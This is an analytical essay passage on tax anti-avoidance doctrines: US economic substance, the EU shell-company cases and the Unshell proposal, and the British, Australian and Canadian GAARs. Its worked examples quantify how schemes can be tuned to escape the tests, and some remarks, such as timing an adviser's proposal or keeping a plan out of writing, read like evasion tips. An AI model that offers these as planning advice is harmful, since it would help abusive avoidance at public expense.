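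Under this approach, the interest on the invented scheme's Treasury bills would not count as evidence of substance, because the bills do not produce the tax saving. A designer would have to find a profit or a reason for the step that does produce it, which is much harder than finding one for the partnership.

The approach has a drawback for ordinary taxpayers. There is no formula for how finely to divide a transaction, and a judge who divides one finely enough can probably find a step that only a tax adviser would have suggested. Companies choose between debt and shares partly for tax reasons, and the Eleventh Circuit remarked in a 2001 case about United Parcel Service that requiring a separate business reason for such choices would prohibit tax planning.

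### What Congress required in 2010

Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o), partly to raise money. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2009), whose staff explain tax bills to Congress, had described an earlier version among the revenue provisions of a health-care bill. According to Wells, in *Economic Substance Doctrine*, the trial judge's doubts in *Coltec* also worried Congress.

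The section ended the disagreement over the two tests. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and the taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for it. Federal income tax effects don't count toward either requirement. Both must be met, so a taxpayer can't make up for a missing purpose with more profit.

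A taxpayer may rely on a real change in position other than profit. Profit counts only if the present value of the expected pre-tax profit is substantial in relation to the present value of the expected net tax benefits, and Congress did not define "substantial". Fees are an expense in this calculation. In response to *Compaq* and *IES*, Congress also told the Treasury to write regulations that treat foreign tax as an expense in appropriate cases. The 10% version of the invented scheme would probably fail, and the 50% version might well pass if the bills counted.

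The profit from the bills also depends on which payments a judge discounts to present value, which is what a future sum is worth today, given that money can earn interest in the meantime. At 4%, interest of $6 million due in a year is worth about $5.8 million now, so discounting the interest alone barely changes the result. But suppose the judge discounts every payment, including the purchase of the bills. The company pays $150 million now and receives $156 million in a year, which is worth $150 million today. The gain is zero for any quantity of bills, and the scheme is back to a loss of $1 million. Under this second method, an investment that earns only the market rate of interest can never add anything, which is surely the better reading of what a scheme contributes. The section does not specify which method to use.

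Earlier codification bills dealt with the problem by also requiring the expected profit to exceed a risk-free rate of return. The invented scheme would fail such a test, because its return is 4% minus the fees. Congress left this requirement out of the 2010 Act. According to the Joint Committee's explanation of the Act, the provision sets no minimum return for the profit test, so a risk-free return is not automatically disqualified.

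The same explanation, though, still lets judges combine or separate the parts of a transaction, including splitting off a tax-avoidance item that someone has bundled with unrelated activities that have non-tax aims. This generalises the *Coltec* approach, and it covers Treasury bills without a rule about their yield. A fixed minimum return would have been easier to apply but also easier to get around, because a designer could have replaced the bills with corporate bonds that yield a little more. A company that already held such bonds would have taken on no new risk.

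Congress also increased what taxpayers owe if they lose. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011), the penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Liability is strict, so honest reliance on an adviser is no defence. The Association likened the automatic penalty to a much higher tax rate on these transactions and asked for guidance about when it applied.

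In the invented example, the company gains $9 million after fees if it wins. If it loses, it pays the $10 million of tax it always owed, plus the penalty. Ignoring interest and legal costs, a company that cares only about the average result would go ahead if its chance of losing were below 90% with no penalty, 75% with the 20% penalty and 64% with the 40% penalty. The company can lose only if it is audited, which may be unlikely. Even the higher penalty therefore leaves a strong incentive to improve the scheme's appearance, especially if better paperwork reduces the risk of losing.

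### Putting a reason on paper

The subjective test gives taxpayers a reason to write down business purposes, and lawyers have long helped them do so. *Sheltering Lawyers* (2006) reports that tax lawyers took part in every aspect of the shelter industry. Among other services, they wrote opinion letters on how likely a court was to uphold the tax treatment. Before 2010, a letter could protect the client from penalties if the court rejected that treatment.

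In *Klamath Strategic Investment Fund v. United States* (2009), investors joined a scheme in which a bank lent large sums that were supposed to fund currency trading. The trial judge found that the investors genuinely wanted to make a profit, but they still lost their deductions. The Fifth Circuit held that the transaction lacked economic substance because the loan money was never going to be used for the risky trades, and that a real profit motive could not make up for this. The investors paid no penalties, however, because they had reasonably relied on their lawyers' opinions.

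In *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States* (2004), a partnership had sold shares with a built-in tax loss, and the judge found neither a prospect of profit nor a business purpose. She upheld the penalties even though two law firms had given favourable advice. The main opinion letter had assumed, on the clients' word, that the parties expected a material profit, so it was not independent evidence of a profit motive.

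Since 2010, an opinion letter has not protected a taxpayer from the economic substance penalty. A written business purpose has become more valuable, because a taxpayer must now pass the subjective test whenever the doctrine applies. Advisers' notes from 2026 show what they expect judges and inspectors to read. Mondaq's *Threshold Relevancy Determination Rejected* advises companies to give each transaction a business "owner" who can explain the need for it, to state the business purpose consistently in tax memos, slides, board papers and press releases, and to avoid project names that suggest a tax objective. Federico and Marshall's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* (2026) is devoted to the subject.

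Much of this advice is sensible record-keeping for a company with a real business reason, but a company without one can follow it too. Renaming a project is pure adaptation, because it changes what an inspector sees without changing the deal. Companies that take this advice will write their internal papers with the inspector in mind, which makes those papers weaker evidence.

Judges therefore compare the paperwork with the deal's terms and with what people did. In *Chemtech Royalty Associates v. United States* (2014), Dow Chemical had put patents into a partnership with foreign banks and paid the partnership royalties to use them. Dow deducted the royalties, while the tax rules allocated much of the partnership's income to the banks, which did not pay US tax on it. The trial judge did not believe Dow's business reasons. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the partnership was a sham, focusing on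 the contracts, which gave the banks a nearly fixed return, protected them against loss and left them little share in any success of the patents. These terms made the banks closer to lenders than to partners, and a better memorandum on the deal's business purpose could not have changed that. Dow could have changed the contracts, but then the banks would have had a real stake in the patents and would have charged for the risk.

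A stated purpose can also be genuine and still not justify the tax benefits. The grocery chain Winn-Dixie bought life insurance on about 36,000 employees and borrowed against the policies. The plan lost money before tax, but the interest deductions made it profitable after tax. The company said that the savings would help pay for employee benefits. The Tax Court held in 1999 that the plan's only purpose was nevertheless to generate deductions. Otherwise, any scheme would pass if the company had a worthy use for the money. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* describes other cases in which judges denied tax benefits because the structure had not delivered its stated business benefit.

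These checks work best when a business reason implies consequences that someone can look for, such as faster claims handling or a partner who can lose money. A vague purpose, such as flexibility or simplification, is harder to disprove because it implies very little, but it is presumably also less persuasive.

### When the doctrine is relevant

The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) concerned a tax plan called Project Soy. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, and its advisers took the plan through sixteen versions and carried it out over four days in December 2018. The company did not try to add profit to the plan's crucial steps or show a purpose for them. It admitted that those steps failed both tests of the economic substance doctrine and argued that the doctrine did not apply to them.

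The plan used a mismatch in a 2017 tax law. US companies could deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries. A separate rule taxed US owners on a subsidiary's earnings each year, but only if they still held it on the last day of the year. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth step, on 28 December, the American company sold its interest in the subsidiary to the group's British parent company. Because the subsidiary now had enough earnings, the American company could treat its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deduct all of it. It also claimed that it owed no tax on the subsidiary's earnings, because it no longer owned the subsidiary on 31 December. It sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

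Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant", and Congress told courts to decide relevance as if it had never passed the section. Liberty Global argued that the doctrine was irrelevant to "basic business transactions", such as setting up a company or choosing how to classify it for tax, and several steps in its transaction were basic in this sense. The majority replied that the transaction was the whole of Project Soy, which was plainly not basic. They wrote that if they accepted the argument, advisers would quickly learn to "inoculate" complex schemes by including basic steps.

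The Federal Circuit had looked at a small part of the deal in *Coltec*, and the Tenth Circuit looked at all of it here. Each approach discounted the feature the taxpayer relied on. The narrow approach lets a court set aside Treasury bills, because they have nothing to do with the tax saving, and the broad one shows when ordinary-looking steps make sense only as parts of the plan. A charitable reading is that judges are not just picking whichever view of the deal defeats the taxpayer, but looking for the set of steps that produces the tax benefit, which may be smaller or larger than the deal as the taxpayer presents it.

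The Tenth Circuit left open whether the doctrine must apply to all the steps of a transaction or none. The trial judge had treated the whole project as one transaction when deciding that the doctrine applied, but then disregarded only the first three steps and taxed the sale in the fourth. Liberty Global objected to this, but the majority held that the company had raised the point too late. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) concludes that companies must define the scope of a transaction carefully.

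Judge Eid dissented. According to Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), she differed from the majority mainly over the role of the word "relevant". She considered the doctrine relevant only when the statute granting the benefit uses a term about economic reality or motive, such as "loss" or "indebtedness". Her reading is close to Lord Hoffmann's distinction in *MacNiven* between commercial and legal concepts. It would give companies more certainty when Congress has offered them a purely formal choice. But a designer could then look for benefits that depend only on formal terms and build a scheme entirely from those.

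The Tax Court had taken a middle position in *Patel* in November 2025. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, had set up small insurance companies to insure his own businesses, which deducted the premiums. The judges held that relevance is a separate question from the two tests and depends on the kinds of transactions to which courts have applied the doctrine before. Courts had applied it to this kind of insurance, so it was relevant. According to The Tax Adviser's *Penalties under codified economic substance doctrine upheld*, the arrangements lacked economic substance and the higher penalty rate applied.

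On 17 August 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global*. Only three of the twelve judges voted for a rehearing. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026) quotes Bret Wells, the scholar the majority had cited, calling Project Soy "devoid of economic consequence except for its potential to glitch the tax system". Olivo (2026), in *Tax Court Can't Override Insurance Regulators, 5th Circ. Told*, reports that an eye doctor and his wife asked the Fifth Circuit in September to reverse what appears to be the *Patel* ruling. The Tax Court follows the law of whichever circuit would hear the appeal, so for now the outcome of a case may depend on where the taxpayer lives.

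The two courts' approaches leave different openings for adaptation. When a court relies on past cases, a designer can read them and look for a kind of transaction they don't cover. The Tenth Circuit's majority found the doctrine relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. A taxpayer can't change Congress's intention by adding bills or memoranda. But judges have to infer that intention from a statute whose drafters often never thought of the transaction, and Judge Eid objects that this leaves honest taxpayers unsure how the law will treat them.

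## Companies that acquire offices, staff and directors to look genuine

Judges give little weight to a business purpose that exists only in a memorandum. An office with people working in it is better evidence. When a group of companies earns income through a subsidiary in a low-tax country, European judges look for such an office to help them decide whether the subsidiary is a shell company, which has little or no activity of its own and often serves only to pass income through a country. But a group can rent an office and hire people just because judges will look for them.

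### Cadbury Schweppes in Dublin

In the 1990s the British confectionery group Cadbury Schweppes had two subsidiaries in Dublin's International Financial Services Centre. They raised money, lent it to other companies in the group and paid tax at 10%. Britain normally didn't tax a foreign subsidiary's profits until the subsidiary paid them out. But under the rules on controlled foreign companies, a British parent owed tax at once if it held more than half of a foreign company that paid less than three-quarters of the tax it would have owed in Britain. In 2000 the tax authority used these rules to claim about £8.6 million on one Dublin subsidiary's profits for 1996.

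Both sides accepted that the group had chosen Dublin solely for the tax regime. The group argued that the claim breached its freedom of establishment, the right under EU law to set up a business in another member state.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Cadbury Schweppes and Cadbury Schweppes Overseas* (2006) that setting up a subsidiary in another member state for its lower tax rate is not in itself an abuse of the freedom of establishment. Britain could tax the British parent company on its Irish subsidiary's profits only if the subsidiary was a "wholly artificial" arrangement for escaping British tax. An intention to save tax was not enough to prove this. Objective circumstances also had to show that the subsidiary did not carry on a genuine business in Ireland, from a fixed place and for an indefinite period.

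The judges wanted this finding to rest on facts that third parties can check, particularly the extent of the company's premises, staff and equipment, so a "letterbox" subsidiary would fail. The group did not have to show that Dublin suited the work better than Britain. The CJEU left the British tribunal to decide whether it could read the British rules, which included a motive test, narrowly enough to comply with EU law.

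This test works well for an honest company, because it can prove that it has an office more easily than it can prove why it opened one. But the CJEU was much more specific than the US Supreme Court had been in *Gregory*, and an adviser could use its examples as a list of things to acquire.

### The price of an office

A company can pay for premises, staff and equipment. Specialist firms will supply an address, a director who lives nearby and a bookkeeper. A company that lends money within its group is especially cheap to equip, because a €200 million loan takes little more work to manage than a €2 million one.

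In an invented example, a company pays €20 million of interest a year to its parent outside the EU. Its home country requires it to withhold 15% of the interest as tax, or €3 million, but charges no withholding tax on interest paid to a genuine company elsewhere in the EU. The group therefore sets up a company in another EU country to receive the interest and pass it on to the parent without further tax. That company's office costs €50,000 a year and its five employees cost €50,000 each, for a total of €300,000. The group is €2.7 million a year better off.

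The office can be worth buying even if some inspectors would still see through it. A refused exemption costs the group €3 million, so a group that cares only about the average result will pay for the office if it reduces the chance of a refusal by more than ten percentage points.

The tax saving grows with the interest, while the cost of the office hardly changes. At €2 million of interest, the tax is €0.3 million, the same as the cost of the office, so the group gains nothing by avoiding it. At €60 million, the tax is €9 million, and five employees can probably still handle the work. A requirement to have an office and staff therefore stops small schemes but has almost no effect on large ones.

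### Following the money through Luxembourg

The CJEU had to look beyond a company's premises in several Danish cases it decided in 2019. EU directives exempt interest and dividends from withholding tax when a company pays them to another company in the same group in a different member state. Denmark had refused the exemption where it thought the recipient was a conduit, a company that receives income only to pass it on.

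One dispute concerned a Danish industrial company that the CJEU called Z Denmark. In September 2005 a private equity fund, made up mostly of Jersey partnerships, lent it 146 million kroner (about €19.6 million) at 9% interest. On 28 April 2006 the fund set up a Luxembourg company and transferred the loan to it. The fund also lent the Luxembourg company the same amount at 9.875%. Z Denmark now owed interest to an EU company, which owed nearly all of it to the fund.

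The Luxembourg company's accounts show interest income of about €2.69 million for 2006 and 2007 together and interest expenses of about €2.67 million, a difference of 0.8% of the income. The company did nothing except own shares in Z Denmark. On 1 November 2007 Z Denmark repaid its loan with the accumulated interest, and the Luxembourg company paid off its debt to the fund on the same day. An office and five employees would have added a few costs but otherwise left these facts unchanged.

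Only the "beneficial owner" of the interest qualifies for the exemption. The CJEU defined this as the company that benefits economically from the interest and can freely decide how to use it. As in *Cadbury Schweppes*, the court said that finding abuse requires both objective circumstances and an intention to obtain the advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

Some of the signs they listed concern the company's own management, balance sheet, costs, staff, premises and equipment, according to Legal 500's *CJEU clarifies abuse and beneficial ownership concepts* (2019). Others concern its income. Simmons & Simmons' *Withholding taxes, abuse and EU Directives* describes one sign of a conduit: the company passes on all or almost all of the interest very soon after receiving it, to recipients who would not qualify for the exemption, and keeps only an insignificant profit. De Brauw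 (2019) adds the contracts between group companies, the way the group financed its internal transactions and the company's inability to make economic use of the income. The law firm Tiberghien also lists a structure set up around the time that major new tax legislation took effect. According to PwC's *CJEU hands down important judgments in Danish cases on beneficial ownership*, there need not be a contractual duty to pass the money on. *Ramsay* likewise did not require a contractual duty to complete the steps.

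Income flows are better evidence here because they bear directly on the purpose of the exemption. An office shows that a company exists, but the issue in the Danish cases was whether the company got to keep the interest. To show that it does, the group has to leave money in Luxembourg that its owners want elsewhere, which defeats at least part of the point of the scheme.

It may be only a small part, though. Suppose the intermediate company in the invented example reports a profit of 5% of the interest, or €1 million, and pays 25% tax on it. That costs the group another €250,000, so it still saves €2.45 million a year. This cost rises with the interest, unlike the rent, but at these tax rates the company would have to keep 54% of the interest as taxable profit before the scheme stopped saving money. A profit of 5% may or may not be "insignificant". The group could also have the company hold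 the money for six months before passing it on. A designer can adjust both the amount and the delay, as with profit added to a tax-driven transaction.

The power to decide freely how to use the money is harder to imitate. If the Luxembourg directors really had it, they could choose not to pay the fund, so a fund that is sure of getting paid probably hasn't given it to them, whatever the minutes of their meetings record. An inspector with several years of payment records can compare them with the minutes.

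The CJEU also required the tax authorities to prove the abuse, although Tiberghien and PwC both report that the authorities need not identify the true beneficial owner. Legal 500 explains that the group's structure is not abusive if the dividends would have been exempt had they been paid directly to the company outside the EU. This is sensible, because the conduit then saves no tax.

### Nordcurrent and the whole life of a company

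In the Danish cases, the authorities of the paying country had refused an exemption. In *Nordcurrent*, which the CJEU decided on 3 April 2025, the Lithuanian tax authority had refused to exempt dividends that a Lithuanian company received from a foreign subsidiary. The company, Nordcurrent, creates and distributes electronic games, according to PwC's *CJEU rules on the application of the general anti abuse provision* (2025). Loyens & Loeff's *CJEU rules on the application of the GAAR under the PSD* calls this the court's first ruling on whether a country may use the anti-abuse rule in the directive on parent companies and subsidiaries to deny an exemption for dividends received.

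The CJEU held that the anti-abuse rule can apply even where the subsidiary is not a conduit. But according to Perman Borg, in *The anti-abuse provision of the parent-subsidiary directive*, an authority must consider all the facts, including the subsidiary's activities before and after it paid the dividends. NOB likewise writes in its *CFE Opinion Statement on the anti-abuse provision in the Parent Subsidiary Directive* that looking only at the moment of the dividend is not enough.

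This helps a subsidiary that ran a real business for years but had wound most of it down by the time it paid out the profits. An inspector who visited on the day of the dividend would find an empty office and might conclude that it had always been empty. By the same principle, a group that rents an office in March for a dividend in April and gives it up in May gains very little evidence that the company is genuine. To make the office convincing, the group has to pay rent for years and give the employees work to do in that time.

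The drawback of this approach is uncertainty. A company can't look up how many years or employees are enough, and an official with thousands of returns to check can't study the whole history of every subsidiary. A rule with fixed numbers would be easier for both.

### The Unshell proposal

The European Commission tried to write such a rule in *Rules to prevent the misuse of shell entities for tax purposes* (2021), a proposed directive usually known as Unshell, which member states would have had to put into national law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *'Unshell'* (2024) describes it as a filter with a series of gateways and acknowledges that shell companies can also have useful commercial functions.

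A company would have had to report on its substance if it met three conditions:

- More than 75% of its revenue over the previous two tax years was "relevant income", which is mostly passive income such as interest, royalties, dividends and rent.
- At least 60% of that income came from or went to other countries, or more than 60% of the book value of its real estate and valuable private property was abroad.
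- It had outsourced its day-to-day administration and its decisions on significant functions during those two years.

An asset test also covered companies that owned things without earning much from them. If shares made up more than 75% of a company's assets by book value, it met the first condition whatever its income. The same applied to real estate and to private possessions such as yachts and artworks.

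The Commission exempted several groups, including listed companies, regulated financial firms and any company with at least five full-time-equivalent employees of its own working exclusively to produce the relevant income. The intermediate company in the invented example has five employees, so it would not have had to report if they all worked on the loans, but it might have if it had only four.

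A company required to report would have declared in its tax return whether it had premises of its own or for its exclusive use, an active bank account of its own in the EU, and either a suitable director or a staff whose members mostly lived in or near the country and were qualified for the work. If it lacked any of these, or could not document them, the authorities would have presumed it was a shell. Other member states would then have ignored the tax treaties and EU exemptions it relied on.

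The drafters evidently anticipated hired directors. A director had to live within reach, have the qualifications and authority to make decisions, and use that authority actively, independently and regularly. The director could not work for an unrelated company or sit on its board, which rules out professionals who serve as nominal directors of many companies. A group could still hire a dedicated director for perhaps €100,000 a year, and officials would find it hard to tell from documents whether that person made independent decisions or just signed what the parent company sent.

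### Diluting passive income

A company slightly above a threshold may find it easier to move below it than to acquire substance. For example, another invented company has revenue of €10 million, of which €7.8 million is interest, so its share of passive income is 78%. If it earns an extra €0.4 million from selling goods, its revenue rises to €10.4 million and the share falls to exactly 75%. The proposal applied only above 75%, so the company would no longer have to report.

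More generally, a company with passive income P and other revenue A would need to add P/0.75 − (P + A) of non-passive revenue to reach the threshold. The intermediate company with only €20 million of interest would need to add about €6.7 million. Because the threshold concerned revenue, not profit, the company could buy €6.7 million of goods and resell them at the same price. If the trading cost 1% of turnover, the company would pay about €67,000 a year to escape the rules, far less than the cost of the office and staff.

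A company would have had to keep diluting its passive income for two years, because the test covered the two previous tax years. The drafters also blocked one shortcut by treating income from services outsourced to associated companies as passive. A holding company would have had to dilute its assets as well, because the asset test covered shares. That test did not cover loans, so a company that only lent money faced just the revenue test.

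The European Parliament wanted to lower the threshold from 75% to 65%, according to an amendment recorded by Parltrack. The company with €20 million of interest would then have needed about €10.8 million of other revenue, and the trading would have cost €108,000 a year instead of €67,000. The amendment would have caught more companies whose share of passive income happened to fall between 65% and 75%, but it would have done little to stop a company that was diluting its income on purpose.

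A company had to report only if it met all three conditions, so it could escape by failing one. On a literal reading, it could also have outsourced its administration while keeping decisions on significant functions with its own board. Escaping at this stage was particularly valuable because the Commission planned for information about reporting companies to be shared automatically among all member states.

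The Commission did not treat its indicators as conclusive. A company presumed to be a shell could rebut the presumption by proving that it had controlled its business and borne the risks. Officials could still find that a company that met every indicator was a shell under national rules, or was not the beneficial owner of its income. General anti-abuse rules would have remained in force alongside the specific one.

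One provision was based on tax savings instead of physical features. A company could ask for an exemption if it showed that its existence did not reduce the tax of its group or owners, by comparing the total tax bill with and without the company. This comparison is much harder to manipulate than a count of employees, because the tax saving is the group's goal. The proposal used it only to exempt companies from the rules. It could not have been the whole test, because *Cadbury Schweppes* protects a genuine subsidiary even if it reduces the group's tax.

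The Commission had some warning that the number of employees was a weak measure. The 50 respondents to its public consultation broadly agreed that shells tend to lack their own bank account and to have directors living elsewhere, but they did not widely agree on whether the number of employees was relevant. The Commission's impact assessment concluded that legitimate and illegitimate shells differ in how people use them, not in how they are built. If that is right, checking a company's offices, staff and directors cannot reliably separate the two. The EU later abandoned the proposal.

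### Whether bought substance achieves anything

Low-tax jurisdictions have also adopted substance requirements since 2019. Corporate groups could respond by moving real work to the jurisdiction, buying the minimum the law requires, or taking their income elsewhere. The first two responses would both create new offices and jobs, so counting these would not show which one a group had chosen.

Comparing staff with income would be more informative. If groups had moved real work, companies with more income should usually have more staff, allowing for the kind of business. If groups had acquired only the minimum staff, companies with €2 million and €60 million of income would have about the same number of employees, and many would have slightly more than any number officials were known to accept. If income had left the country, researchers would need to find out whether it had returned to where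 the group does its business or moved to another low-tax country.

The European Commission could not offer such measurements for its Unshell proposal. It estimated that shell companies in the EU caused around €20 billion in lost tax and expected the proposal to recover some of it, but it acknowledged a "severe lack of data" on these companies and said they had no generally accepted definition. Its claim that the rules would work was a forecast, and it expected them to provide better information, among other benefits.

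One can reasonably argue that offices and staff acquired to look genuine still serve the law's purpose. The CJEU protects foreign subsidiaries because it wants businesses to take part in the economic life of other member states. The group in the invented example pays five real employees in Dublin and rents from a local landlord. Whatever its motive, it takes part in the Irish economy to some extent, and so has complied if judged by that aim.

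The withholding tax exemption is meant instead to stop two countries from taxing the same interest. Having employees doesn't serve that purpose if the company sends the money to a country outside the EU the next day. The same office can therefore count as compliance under one rule and adaptation under another.

I find the argument weaker when the gains and losses are compared by country. The country where the interest arises loses €3 million a year, while another country gains €0.3 million in wages and rent. If the employees have little useful work to do, even that spending is mostly waste, like the money that loan applicants spend on inflating their figures in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. The better defence of the requirement is that it makes small schemes unprofitable. In the example, any group with less than €2 million of interest a year would do better to pay the tax. If most conduits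 are that small, the rule would stop most of them, though most of the money might still escape the tax.

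## General anti-avoidance rules that make no single feature decisive

A company could have calculated how much trading it needed to escape Unshell's thresholds. Legislators can avoid publishing such numbers by writing a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a statute that denies tax benefits from abusive arrangements without listing their forms. Judges apply a broad standard to all the circumstances after the taxpayer has acted. Britain, Australia and Canada each have a GAAR with a different standard, and planners can still adapt to each one to some extent.

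### Britain: a reasonable course of action

The British rule, in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*, covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, which includes much ordinary tax planning. HMRC must also show that an arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax provisions involved. A judge considers all the circumstances, including whether the result fits the policy of those provisions, whether the arrangement involved contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The Act lists possible signs of abuse, such as a tax loss much larger than the economic loss, but none is conclusive.

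Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Hatjantonas (2012) traces it to a 2011 report by Graham Aaronson QC. Even if judges think a scheme is unreasonable, they must let it stand if they accept that a reasonable person could disagree. A taxpayer who loses pays the tax and, usually, a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

HMRC first refers a case to the GAAR Advisory Panel, a committee of independent tax specialists. The panel's opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account. Two of its opinions concern the tax charge on loans from small companies to their owners. An owner can borrow the company's profits instead of taking a taxable dividend, so Parliament taxes the company on loans still unpaid nine months after its accounting year ends.

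In the case behind the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice* (2020), Mr X owned 95% of a property company and owed it about £1.6 million. Unless he repaid it by 30 September 2015, the company would owe about £399,000 in tax. His advisers sent a plan on 16 September. Mr X set up a Guernsey company with £1,000 of capital, which then issued him 1,999,000 more £1 shares without requiring immediate payment. Because he promised to pay for them if the company ever called for the money, the advisers valued it at £2 million. On 25 September he transferred its shares to the property company to settle his debt. This replaced his debt to the property company with a promise to pay its new subsidiary, and he kept the cash.

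The advisers had also given the Guernsey company some "substance" by arranging for it to provide consultancy services to Mr X in return for an option to acquire an annuity from him. The panel saw no evidence of any services and treated the consultancy as one more contrived step, much as the Lords had treated the strike price in *Scottish Provident*. It concluded that the arrangement was not a reasonable course of action.

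The taxpayer won in April 2022. Out-Law News (2022) reports that a company had lent its majority shareholder £10.8 million, which the shareholder repaid shortly before the deadline with money borrowed from the company's own subsidiary. The panel found that the arrangements "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the law and exploited a shortcoming in it. It still considered them reasonable because the subsidiary's loan was an ordinary one at a commercial interest rate and could itself lead to a tax charge later. The panel also thought the law's failure to cover loans within a group was too "big and obvious" a gap for the GAAR to fill.

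The table compares these opinions with a third, described by Ross Martin, about homebuyers who claimed that stamp duty applied to only £1 of a £1 million purchase.

| Arrangement | Fits the policy? | Contrived steps? | Exploits a shortcoming? | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guernsey company | No | Yes | Yes | Unreasonable |
| Loan from a subsidiary | No | No | Yes | Reasonable |
| £1 home purchase | No | Yes | No | Unreasonable |

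Only the column for contrived steps matches the panel's view in all three cases. Three opinions are too few to establish a rule, and the panel had other reasons in 2022, but a planner would probably conclude that existing companies and ordinary loans are safer.

The accountancy firm BKL drew more detailed lessons in *Participator loans* (2022), which lists three factors that seemed to decide the case and adds that evidence of repeated recycling of loans would probably have changed the result. The shareholder had repaid the subsidiary with a new loan from the parent company, but the panel found no evidence that anyone had planned this from the start, so an adviser could learn from the case not to put such a plan in writing.

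HMRC later found groups making and repaying loans in a chain, which let owners take out growing amounts without any tax charge. According to *Close company shareholders* (2024), the existing rules specific to these loans could not catch this. HMRC did not say that the 2022 opinion had encouraged it. Parliament responded with a specific rule for arrangements made from 30 October 2024, under which the tax is still due even if the owner repays the loan.

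Replacing a new company with an existing one may not always help. On 30 January 2026, the panel gave two opinions about people who tried to reduce inheritance tax by giving company shares to an employee trust. In one scheme they acquired shares in a company for the purpose, and in the other they used an existing company. HMRC published both opinions to help people recognise abusive arrangements, whereas it had presented the 2022 opinion as a way to recognise arrangements that may not be abusive. This suggests that using an existing company did not protect the second scheme. Parliament has also added fixed tests for such trusts. According to HMRC's *IHTM42902*, one exemption now requires the giver to have held the shares for two years, a test an owner can meet by waiting.

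### Australia: eight matters and one purpose

Under Part IVA of Australia's *Income Tax Assessment Act 1936*, judges ask whether someone took part in a scheme for the dominant purpose of getting a taxpayer a tax benefit. They must consider eight matters:

- how the scheme was entered into or carried out
- its form and substance
- its timing and duration
- the tax result it would otherwise achieve
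- any change in the taxpayer's financial position
- any change in the financial position of people connected with the taxpayer
- any other consequences for them
- the nature of those connections

JWS (2024), an Australian law firm, says that a taxpayer's private motives are irrelevant and that choosing one form of transaction over another for tax reasons is not enough by itself for the anti-avoidance rule to apply. Adding a commercial reason is not a complete defence, because the Federal Court of Australia has held that a scheme with a commercial purpose can still have a dominant purpose of saving tax.

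In a 2023 case, the Federal Court of Australia reached opposite results on two nearly identical sets of steps. Alexander Springer lived abroad and was a beneficiary of a family trust. In June 2012 the trust allotted A$2.64 million of income to a new company that he controlled, and the company paid corporate tax on it. On 1 May 2013 the company paid a dividend back to the trust, which passed it on to Springer free of further Australian tax. The trust did the same with A$2.65 million of income from the following year, and the company paid that dividend on 27 February 2014. The tax authority assessed Springer for almost A$1.2 million of tax for each year, as if the trust had paid him directly.

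Grieve and Wilmore (2023), in *Guardian*, explain why Part IVA applied only to the 2013 income. When the trust allotted the 2012 income, nothing suggested that the company would pay it back as a dividend. Springer only later became uneasy about the cash in the company, and his accountants then proposed the dividend. By June 2013 this had become a strategy. The judges accepted that the money had gone in a circle both times, but said that circularity describes a scheme's form and doesn't explain how people came to carry it out. They also refused to count how many of the eight matters pointed each way, and said that both years would have failed on a simple count.

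This shows planners that the date of an idea matters. If an adviser proposes the dividend only after the trust has allotted the income, the record looks like that of 2012, even if the adviser had planned the dividend all along. The same taxpayer can't easily use this method twice, because the first use becomes evidence that the second was planned. A promoter could sell it to a new customer each year, but judges can also consider the purpose of the advisers who carried out the scheme.

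Changing the paperwork helps a taxpayer less when the result itself is suspicious. In *Merchant v Commissioner of Taxation* (2025), the Federal Court upheld the use of Part IVA against a share sale between related parties. The seller had claimed a large capital loss, but effective control of the shares had not changed.

### Canada: a lower threshold and more indicators

Canada's earlier rule did not apply to a transaction undertaken primarily for genuine non-tax purposes, so a taxpayer could avoid it by making the business reason outweigh the tax reason. For transactions from 1 January 2024, the *Fall Economic Statement Implementation Act, 2023* (2024) allows the rule to apply if the tax benefit was one of the main purposes, however good the other reasons were.

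Parliament also gave judges guidance on economic substance. A significant lack of it "tends to indicate" that a transaction misuses or abuses the tax law. The Act lists three factors that may establish such a lack, without excluding others:

- The taxpayer's chances of gain and loss stay almost entirely unchanged, for example because of circular payments or offsetting positions.
- The expected tax benefit exceeds the expected return apart from tax.
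- The purpose was entirely or almost entirely to obtain the tax benefit.

Advisor.ca's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* notes that a lack of substance is not abusive in itself. The tax authority must still prove abuse.

Disputes take years to reach a court, so the invented Treasury bill scheme is a more convenient test of the new factors than a decided case. Apart from tax, the scheme returns 4% of the value of the bills, less $1 million. With $275 million of bills, the return is $10 million, which equals the tax saving, so the tax benefit no longer exceeds the return. Under section 7701(o), an American judge has to decide how large a profit is "substantial", but a designer can calculate the return needed under this Canadian factor.

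The other factors are harder to satisfy. If the company already held the bills, moving them into a partnership doesn't change its chances of gain or loss. Having a sister company borrow the money is unlikely to help either, because the Act generally combines the positions of related taxpayers. The designer would have to add an investment that the group would not otherwise have made and that could lose money. That investment changes the group's economic position, but the tax benefit may still be unrelated to it.

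The penalty is 25% of the tax, and a taxpayer can avoid it by disclosing the transaction to the tax authority. The penalty also does not apply to anyone who reasonably relied on the transaction being "identical or almost identical" to one in official guidance or a court decision. This exception protects people who follow the law as courts have explained it. It also gives planners a reason to copy schemes that courts have upheld, although copying one does not guarantee the tax benefit.

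### Rules, standards and what a planner can predict

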